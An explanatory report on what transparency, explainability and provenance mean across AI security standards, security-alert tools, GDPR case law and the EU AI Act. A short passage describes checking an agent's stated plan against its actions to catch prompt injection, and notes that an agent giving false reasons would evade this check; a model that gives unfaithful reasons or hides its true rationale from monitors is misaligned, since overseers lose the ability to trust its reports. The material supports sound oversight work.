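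Kerckhoffs's principle works quite well for the bank. If the bank checks payslips, an applicant gains nothing by knowing how much to exaggerate their income, so publishing the formula does little harm. The principle is harder to apply to an image classifier or a language model. Someone who has the model's internal numbers can search systematically for inputs that fool it, and there is no equivalent of a payslip to check. Developers would have to retrain the model or add other defences, because they can't protect it by changing a key.

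*General controls*, a page of the AI Exchange run by OWASP, an open community that works on software security, includes advice that directly contradicts Kerckhoffs. One control (a measure that reduces a risk), named DISCRETE, tells organisations to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. It counts attackers being less familiar with the type of model as an advantage. Organisations have to weigh this control against another one, on transparency. The May 2024 version of the page said that transparency "requires" more openness about technical aspects of the model, while the current version says that it "may require" this.

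### Two entries in the OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes transparency from explainability more clearly than ETSI does. Its entry on transparency is about informing users of a system's general properties:

- roughly how the model works
- how the developers trained it
- what type of data they used, and from what source
- how accurate and robust its output should be
- what security risks remain.

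With this information, users can decide how much to rely on the system, what data to send it, and what precautions to take. At its simplest, transparency means telling people that an AI model is involved. The entry adds that this is "something else than explainability of model decisions".

A separate entry defines explainability as explaining how individual decisions are made. An explanation can help users trust a model, or stop them from trusting it too much, for example when they notice that its reasoning is crude or wrong. Explanations can also help security assessors find risks.

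The OWASP AI Exchange already had entries on transparency and explainability in May 2024. Its editors have since added data sources, remaining security risks and the advice about what data to send to the transparency entry. The description of explainability is still the same short paragraph, which names no methods and gives no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

This terminology could spread through security standards. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the project has contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European security standard for the AI Act, and another 70 to the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, though those pages may not have included these two entries.

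The OWASP AI Exchange gives its most detailed advice on a model's stated reasons under a different control, oversight. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, often write out a plan or chain of thought as they work. The Exchange advises operators to compare this text with what the agent does. If an agent says it will summarise a document but then starts sending emails, the mismatch is a strong sign that something has corrupted its reasoning. The cause might be a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

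Security engineers also monitor the rationale an agent gives for its actions, checking it against the record of what the agent did. This catches an agent whose words and actions differ, but it would not catch one that does what it announced and gives false reasons for doing it.

### Does the AI Controls Matrix keep provenance and explanation apart?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains that companies and auditors can use. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) accompany the matrix. Three of the matrix's controls are relevant here.

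GRC-13, "Explainability Requirement", is in the governance, risk and compliance domain. It reads: "Establish, document, and communicate the degree of explainability needed for the AI Services." The guidelines recommend methods familiar to machine learning researchers, including SHAP, saliency maps, counterfactuals, and LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original model's behaviour around one case. Providers should also supply explanations of the model when they deploy it.

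The next control in the same domain, GRC-14 ("Explainability Evaluation"), requires companies to assess how explainable their AI services are, and to record and report the result with any limitations or exceptions.

DSP-20, "Data Provenance and Transparency", in the data security and privacy domain, requires companies to "document and trace data sources" and "make the data source available according to legal and regulatory requirements". Under the guidelines, companies should record where the data came from and what happened to it, with hashes or digital signatures, logs that nobody can alter, and records of consent and licences.

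The matrix treats provenance and explanation as separate controls, with different names, numbers and domains. The methods listed under GRC-13 do not include tracing data sources, and DSP-20 does not require companies to explain outputs or attribute them to training data. A company can know where every training example came from without knowing which ones influenced a particular answer.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for GRC-14 mix transparency with explainability. They give model providers ten recommendations for evaluating explainability, none of which mentions explanations. The Alliance advises providers to publish model cards (short standard documents) with performance figures, summaries of the training data, evaluation methods and limitations. It also advises them to disclose risks such as bias, issue transparency reports, and keep everything up to date. This is good advice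 about documentation, but much of it would fit the entry on transparency in the OWASP AI Exchange, which treats explainability separately.

So a provider could follow all ten guidelines for GRC-14 without looking at any explanations. The bank, for example, could publish a model card with the formula's error rate and a summary of the old borrower records, but the card wouldn't tell an applicant why she was refused. The provider would still have to address GRC-13, whose guidelines do call for explanations and for evaluating their clarity, consistency and fairness. The gap is therefore serious mainly when someone relies on GRC-14 alone, for instance when a contract or questionnaire asks whether the supplier has "evaluated explainability".

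Auditors of companies that use AI get different instructions for the same control, GRC-14. The Cloud Security Alliance tells them to verify that the company has a formal process for evaluating the explainability of AI services before deployment, has documented limitations such as black-box models, and has tested explanations on end users "for clarity and interpretability". The company might need evidence about explanations to pass such an audit, but receive a model card from a provider that had followed the guidelines for GRC-14.

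Even the auditors' version leaves out faithfulness, and clarity is a poor substitute for it. The bank's letter states clearly that the applicant's employment history was too short. A panel of end users would probably approve the letter unless they also had the formula to check it against.

The matrix also uses "transparency" in more than one sense. In DSP-20 it means making data sources available to those with a legal right to know them, while the transparency reports under GRC-14 cover the model's performance and risks. The guidelines make each meaning fairly clear, so this is less likely to mislead a careful auditor than GRC-14's use of "explainability".

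### What an analyst needs from an explanation

Analysts in a security operations centre need explanations for a more urgent reason than an audit. They watch for attacks on an organisation's computers and triage the alerts that software raises about suspicious activity, deciding which to dismiss and which to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI to reduce this workload.

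Nearly all alerts are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large site where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. At that rate, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags just 1% of harmless alerts would still flag about 100 harmless alerts for every real attack it finds. Overloaded analysts cope by skimming, suppressing whole categories of alerts, or trusting the software's severity score, and attackers can exploit all three habits.

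An analyst in this position needs an explanation that helps her quickly confirm or reject the alert and decide what to do next. She has little use for a complete account of the model. She might need to know that an internet address on a list of known threats triggered the alert, so that she can look the address up. This fits Miller's finding that people want one or two relevant causes.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested which style of explanation works best for such decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each alert came with a recommendation from an AI assistant. Two senior analysts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

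Every participant saw four alerts with each style of explanation, in varying order:

- Confidence: bars and colours showed how likely the assistant's judgement was to be right.
- Written rationale: two or three sentences, generated by a GPT model, went from an observation to a conclusion.
- Counterfactual: a panel described what would have changed the recommendation, for example if the address had not been on the threat list. Some panels had sliders for trying out other values.
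- Hybrid: participants saw a confidence bar and could open a written rationale beneath it.

| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

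Participants made the most correct decisions with the hybrid and the counterfactuals. The four-point difference between those two was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because it amounts to about four alerts out of the 96 decisions behind each percentage. Counterfactuals took the longest and felt like the most work, but one senior analyst valued them because "counterfactuals tell me how much I should care". Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

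The study is reasonable evidence that the form of an explanation affects decisions, at least in a simulation. It isn't evidence that an explanation is better than none, because every alert came with one. Rajhans also didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful or report how often the assistant's recommendations were correct.

The last omission makes the trust scores hard to interpret. Rajhans describes them as trust calibration, which should mean that people trust the assistant when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. But the scores come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score may only mean that people trusted the assistant more. Rajhans also calls the changes of mind under the hybrid style "justified", but the definition counts any change, including from a right answer to a wrong one. The accuracy figures are therefore a better guide than either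 measure.

Rajhans also recommends logging which explanations an analyst opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. The explanations would then be part of an audit trail much like ETSI's. The log would show that the analyst had opened an explanation before dismissing an alert, but not that the explanation was correct.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that relying on such reasons is risky. An AI system may label a detection a false positive, or a firewall change low risk, and a busy team may accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence. Dykstra argues that for security, a basis in evidence that people can inspect matters more than fluent wording. The address on the threat list meets this standard because the analyst can check the list herself. A sentence that only calls the traffic "consistent with normal behaviour" meets it only if it comes with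 the records she would need to compare.

An analyst who confirms an attack may next ask for "attribution", which in security usually means working out who was behind it, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. ETSI lists attribution alongside identity and non-repudiation as an element of security assurance. For a machine learning researcher, attribution of the alert that flagged the attack would more likely mean a set of scores showing how much the internet address, the time of day and the volume of traffic each contributed to the model's output.

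## Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation, and of what?

The refused loan applicant can't inspect the model as a researcher can, or the logs as an analyst can, so she can make the bank explain its decision only if the law requires it to. In the European Union, she would turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Scholars argued for years over whether it gives people a right to an explanation. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that it does, for important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement.

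### What the regulation provides

The GDPR gives people rights against a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. In the loan example, this is the bank. Five articles and one recital are relevant:

| Provision | What it gives the applicant | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" | Whenever the bank gives her information under the other articles |
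| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice that automated decision-making exists, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and likely consequences | Around the time the bank collects her data |
| Article 15 | The same information, if she asks | At any time |
| Article 22 | Protection from important decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions. If the exception is a contract or her consent, she can have a person step in, give her point of view and contest the decision | After the decision |
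| Recital 71 | The safeguards in Article 22, plus "an explanation of the decision reached" | After the decision |

The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself, so anyone who argued for a binding right had to base it on the articles.

The duty to give information about the "logic" applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 covers, which involve no real human judgement and have legal or similarly serious effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

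### The system or the decision?

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how input features relate to predictions. People could then find out which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority.

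Goodman and Flaxman considered three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies keep them secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning does not work the way people reason. They thought that Article 13 would reduce the secrecy and that Article 12 would help people without technical knowledge. Neither article makes a neural network easier to explain, and they saw that as a task for researchers.

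Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the claim confused different kinds of explanation. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. For the loan applicant, the possibilities are:

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
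|---|---|---|
| How the system works | "We score income, debts and late payments, and the score determines whether you get the loan." | The same statement |
| Why it decided this case | Usually impossible, because nobody has made the decision yet | "You scored 494. Your two late payments cost you 40 points." |

(They allow for an exception in the case of simple models. If the bank published its whole formula, the applicant could work out her result in advance.)

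Popular accounts had promised people an explanation of why the system decided their case, after the decision. Wachter and colleagues looked for a binding right to this in three places and did not find one:

- Article 22 lists safeguards, but an explanation is not among them. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in this article. The final text has it only in the recital, and Wachter and colleagues infer that the legislators did this on purpose.
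- Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people before a decision, when they can only describe the system.
- Article 15 lets people ask after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and "envisaged consequences" suggests something still to come. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, most countries had limited a similar right to general information about the system.

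Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed" about the system in general. They admitted that the wording of Article 15 left the question open, and that courts might later read a right to explanation into the safeguards of Article 22.

*Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) argues that both sides had paid too little attention to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Powles consider the right to this information a right to an explanation, whatever people call it. Wachter and colleagues had themselves described the right to be informed as a limited right to an explanation of how systems function, so the denial in their paper's title was broader than their argument. Selbst and Powles predicted that the first company to be sued would cite that title.

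They proposed judging information by what it allows a person to do. It should be meaningful to someone without technical training, and it should at least help her use her rights, for example by showing whether she has grounds for a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe a method, such as a list of the main factors, because some complex models might be easier to explain differently.

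Selbst and Powles also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the system, together with the applicant's data, also explains her result. This is plainly true of the bank's formula, since anyone who has it and the numbers 32, 10 and 2 can calculate 494.

However, neither side thought that the GDPR required a complete explanation, and a partial one may describe the system accurately without explaining the decision. In Górski's example, the main factor in the model overall may not be the one that decided a particular application. An applicant who knew only the overall weights would probably look for the reason in the wrong place. Selbst and Powles might answer that such information is not meaningful to her. They say much the same about a list of features without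 weights, which would allow some checking for errors but explain little. The distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision is therefore useful, but it doesn't establish which kind of explanation the law requires.

Edwards and Veale were more cautious in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018). They called Article 22 and Recital 71 together a "strange mishmash of texts" that did not clearly require explanations, and warned that countries might interpret it in different ways.

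### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency, and each company can say that the other is responsible for the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to deal with this more basic problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and outlined its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only sent information to its clients, who made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

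The CJEU said that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay. The effect on the loan applicant, OQ, was serious enough because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

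A narrower interpretation would have left a gap in OQ's right to meaningful information about the logic under Article 15(1)(h). SCHUFA would have had the information but no duty to provide it, while the bank might have had the duty but generally wouldn't have had the information.

The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by having an employee sign off on whatever the score suggests. Selbst and Powles had already cited draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which said that a token human check would not take a decision outside Article 22.

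The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. If a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case, the reliance is clearly strong enough, but a lender might instead treat the score as one of several factors. The agency's duty to explain therefore depends partly on how its clients use its scores, which the agency may not know.

The judgment also settled whether the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions in Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object, an ambiguity Wachter and colleagues had noted. The CJEU called it a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

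### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, relying on trade secrecy.

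An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law by telling CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, so CK challenged that decision in another court.

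This court appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert concluded that the agency had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

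The CJEU instead held that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used their data to reach a specific result. The words "procedure" and "principles" come from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, where the English has "logic". Wachter and colleagues had supported their narrow reading with the German version, which refers to intended consequences, and Selbst and Powles had supported their flexible one with the French and Dutch, which refer to useful information. The CJEU treated the different meanings of "meaningful" across the language versions as complementary.

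The Court called this "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result of the decision. Here it followed the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the independent advice the judges received before ruling. The Court's main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it.

This is close to the position of Selbst and Powles, who had proposed judging whether information is meaningful by whether it lets a person contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22 does not mention an explanation and that Recital 71 is not binding. But the CJEU based the right on Article 15, which is binding, and used the recital to interpret it.

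### Why the algorithm is not enough

To meet this duty, the controller has to find a simple way to explain the criteria or the reasoning behind the decision, even if the model is complicated, so that the person can understand which of her data the controller used and how. Handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail is not enough, because the CJEU considered neither concise and intelligible enough.

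"Transparent" therefore means something different in the GDPR than in much machine learning research. A bank that gave an applicant every number inside a neural network would be transparent in Preece and colleagues' sense, which concerns a model's inner workings, but it would not meet the GDPR's transparency requirement because the applicant couldn't understand the information. The invented bank's formula has only three short terms, so the bank could probably include it in an explanation, with a sentence or two about what it means.

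The explanation must also cover the principles "actually" applied. The bank's refusal letter is concise and easy to understand, but it does not meet this requirement because it attributes the refusal to a factor outside the formula. In machine learning terms, the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. The CJEU did not specify how to measure faithfulness.

It also did not give CK everything the expert wanted her to have to check the explanation. If the national court confirmed that the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described, the agency would have to explain the difference. But an applicant who receives a plausible letter may not suspect that anything is wrong. She might need a data protection authority or a court to compare the letter with the model.

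### The hint at counterfactuals

For credit profiles like CK's, the CJEU suggested that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the statement that the loan applicant would have succeeded with no late payments.

The CJEU presented this as a possibility for the national court to consider, so controllers may not have to provide counterfactuals, and a single one may not be enough. The sentence about late payments does not disclose that the bank also considered income and debts. A better version would show how changing each of the three figures would have affected the outcome.

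As Huang and Grote found, counterfactuals are also poor at exposing mistakes, such as the clerk's typing error in the debt figure. The opening words of Article 15(1) of the GDPR separately entitle her to see the personal data themselves, where she could find the incorrect figure. She would need both the data and the explanation to know that she was refused the loan because of the mistake.

If the bank got the applicant's data from someone else, Article 15(1)(g) lets her ask for any available information about their source. This is separate from her right to an explanation of how the bank used the data to reach a decision. The Austrian court had asked whether that explanation must also include the origin of the input variables, and the CJEU did not list this in its answer. Neither right expressly entitles her to find out which earlier borrowers' records shaped the formula, which would be a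 question for training-data attribution.

### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet because, as a rule, it denied people access to information if access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the data protection authority or the court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to that authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

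The German security office's advice on transparency left open who decides what a person needs to know. Under the GDPR, the company cannot make the final decision. In practice, however, it makes the first one, so an applicant who does not complain will get only what the company chooses to tell her. The authority may also agree that the exact weights should stay secret, but that would matter less than it seems, because the CJEU does not regard a formula as an adequate explanation.

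### A separate right for borrowers

The GDPR right still depends on the word "solely". If a loan officer seriously considers each application and uses the score as one piece of evidence, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the bank need not explain the logic under Article 15(1)(h). (The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86.)

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for borrowers. It has applied since 20 November 2026, through national implementing laws, and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can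 also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

The duty falls on the lender, whereas in SCHUFA the explanation had to come from the agency. Lenders that buy scores will therefore need to know enough to explain them, although the CJEU observed that they generally lack this information. Agencies may again object that the information is secret.

Neither the directive nor the GDPR clearly requires a justification in Górski's sense, meaning reasons why the decision is acceptable. The bank has to tell the applicant that her late payments lowered her score by 40 points. It does not obviously have to show that the deduction is fair, but she can use the explanation to argue that it isn't.

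### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

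The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal leaves the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15 unchanged, so the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet would still apply to that phrase.

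Another proposed change would let controllers refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, which could make the right harder to use. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and netzpolitik.org reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection. A loan applicant who wants to contest an automated refusal should face less risk of being turned away, because the CJEU named contesting automated decisions as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

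## What do transparency and explanation mean in the EU AI Act?

The GDPR gives rights to people whose personal data an organisation uses, while the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) works more like product safety law, with rules for AI systems and duties for the companies that make and use them. Several of these duties are called transparency, though they cover subjects ranging from a conversation with a chatbot to all of a model's training data. Few of them would help someone find out why a bank refused her a loan.

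Article 3 of the original Act defines 68 terms, including "deep fake", "instructions for use" and "floating-point operation" (a single step of computer arithmetic), but not transparency, explainability or interpretability. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, adding definitions of small and mid-sized companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, still contains no definition of the three words.

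The Act comes closest to defining transparency in Recital 27 (the original Act is reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). The recital recalls seven ethical principles that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019. Under the principle of transparency, people should develop and use AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". They should also tell people when they are dealing with AI, tell deployers what a system can and cannot do, and tell affected people about their rights. In the loan example, this covers logs, notice, documentation and some kind of explanation.

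The principles are expressly non-binding, and the preamble describes them inconsistently. Recital 59, on law enforcement, warns of AI systems that are not sufficiently "transparent, explainable and documented", as though explainability were not part of transparency.

### Who owes what to whom

The binding articles are more specific. Most of their obligations depend on whether a company is a provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, or a deployer, which uses it professionally. Some apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and certain systems in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

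| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | About what | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | A design that lets the deployer interpret the output, with instructions for use | The system and its outputs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | The people who oversee it | The means to interpret the output correctly, and to override it | Outputs, as they arise | As for Article 13 |
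| 26(11) | Deployer of an Annex III system | People about whom it makes or helps to make decisions | Notice | The use of the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | Notice that it is AI | The interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider | Anyone who comes across the content | A machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | AI-made audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
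| 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to the system | Notice | Emotion recognition, or sorting people by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The audience | A visible disclosure | Deep fakes, and some published texts on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| 53(1)(a) and (b) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model | Technical documentation | The model and how the provider developed it | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
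| 53(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | A summary | The content used for training | As for the documentation |
| 86 | Deployer of an Annex III system | A person affected by a decision | An explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but with doubts |

As Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, points out, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The invented bank built its formula for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer, and under Article 13 it would owe the instructions to itself. If it had bought a scoring system, the seller would be the provider. (A lawyer might argue that a formula with three terms is not an AI system at all, because Recital 12 distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems". The example assumes that it is one.)

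### Interpreting an output

Article 13 comes closest to the vocabulary of machine learning research. It requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*).

The deployer has to interpret the model's output, not the model itself. A loan officer can interpret a score of 494 without knowing how the model computed it, if she knows that the pass mark is 520, how often earlier borrowers with similar scores failed to repay, and what might distort the score. A black-box model with good instructions might therefore be enough, even if it is not interpretable in Rudin's sense or transparent at any of Lipton's three levels.

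Recital 72 goes further, stating that deployers should "understand how the AI system works", but a recital cannot add a duty that the article leaves out, as the argument over Recital 71 of the GDPR showed. If Recital 72 were binding, a provider could hardly sell a large neural network without some account of its internals.

The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, among other things. They must also describe any capability of the system to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and include information that helps deployers interpret the output. These last two requirements apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation function could argue that the first doesn't apply to it. The second is harder to avoid, because deployers must be able to interpret the output of every high-risk system.

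*Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, recommends explainability techniques as a direct way to supply both items. This is reasonable, since feature attributions could show the loan officer that late payments lowered the score. But Article 13 does not name a technique, and a provider might satisfy it with a table of scores and default rates.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available (in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces). Suppose the bank shows its loan officer the language model's letter beside the score, as an interpretation tool. She would conclude that the application failed because of a short employment history, and she would be wrong. Because the interpretation must be correct, Article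 14 requires something close to faithfulness, but it applies that standard to the officer's understanding rather than to the explanation she reads.

Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust. A tool that helps people interpret outputs could also make them less likely to question those outputs. In Rajhans's experiment with security alerts, for example, novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically.

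Articles 13 and 14 give the refused applicant nothing directly, because the information goes to the bank and its staff, but she could still benefit from them. The instructions must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs. This is the traceability of Recital 27, and it resembles ETSI's run-time explicability. A loan officer who knew how to read the log could find the clerk's typing error in the debt figure.

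### Recognising AI

Transparency has a much simpler meaning in Article 50: people can recognise when they are dealing with AI or with content that AI produced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe its purpose as reducing deception, impersonation, manipulation and fraud. The guidelines are not binding, but companies that ignore Article 50 itself risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

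A company can usually meet this duty in Article 50 by having its chatbot open with a line such as "You are interacting with an AI system". The Commission does not accept "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) on its own, because it doesn't make clear that the user is talking to a machine or what this means for them. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough either. The duty does not require the company to explain how the chatbot works, and publishing the chatbot's entire architecture would not satisfy it.

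The Commission asks more of AI agents, which might make bookings or negotiate contracts. They should disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, so that people know who is accountable for the consequences. Even these disclosures do not explain why an agent chose a particular hotel or price.

If the applicant applied through the bank's chatbot, Article 50(1) would require the chatbot's provider to make sure she knew it was AI. That duty would not extend to telling her that the formula that refused her was also an AI system. The Commission's examples of systems outside Article 50(1) include decision-support systems that run in the background, where people see an output but cannot interact with the system.

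Article 26(11) will close this gap from December 2027, but only for new systems and for older ones whose design changes significantly after that. A bank with such a system will have to tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. Under Recital 93, it should also tell them about their right to an explanation. The Commission regards the notices under Articles 26 and 50 as complementary, and companies may combine them. It also notes that Article 50(1) has a different purpose from the information duties in data protection law and does not affect them. While Article 26(11) does not apply to the bank's current formula, the applicant is entitled to notice about it only under the GDPR, and only if the decision was fully automated.

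The refusal letter falls under Article 50(2), since AI generated the text and sent it to someone outside the bank. The provider of the letter-writing system must mark the text, for instance with a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content), so that software can detect that AI generated it. Article 50(4) does not require the bank to label the letter visibly, because the bank did not publish it to inform the public. The applicant would therefore have to run the letter through a detection tool to learn that a language model wrote it. The tool would not show whether the reason given in the letter, such as employment history or late payments, was the real reason for the refusal.

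The score does not need a mark, because the Commission excludes outputs that are just a short sequence of numbers. It also excludes an AI agent's chain of thought, which it treats as an intermediate processing step rather than synthetic content. That exclusion is less clear when a product shows the chain of thought to its users, since Article 50(2) otherwise covers readable AI-generated text. A mark would identify the reasoning as machine-written but would not show whether it produced the answer.

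In the guidelines, provenance means the history of a piece of content, such as which program made or altered an image. Companies may use provenance records to mark their content, but they do not have to keep a complete history. For a general-purpose model, however, provenance usually means where the training data came from.

### The summary of training content

Article 53 applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. These include the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give separate documentation to companies that build on the models. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, part of a training course on AI and data protection, the documentation for companies includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the type and provenance of its training data.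 The bank would receive this documentation if it built its own letter-writing system on the model, but not necessarily if it bought a finished one.

The public gets only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Under Recital 107, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. Providers could list the main data collections and add a "narrative explanation" of other sources. This explanation is about where data came from, whereas the explanation in Article 86 is about a decision about a person.

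Such a summary contains no information about why the model produced a particular output. Suppose the language model drafts two letters about the same refusal, giving the late payments as the reason in one and employment history in the other. The model and the summary of its training content are the same in both cases, so the summary can't explain why the letters differ. The cause must be something that changed between them, such as the instructions the model received or the randomness in how language models choose words.

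Even a list of every training document would show only what the model could have learned from, not which documents made it more likely to mention employment history. Estimating that would take training-data attribution. A reader of the summary might notice a large collection of consumer finance websites and suspect that the phrase came from there, but they would still need to test that hypothesis.

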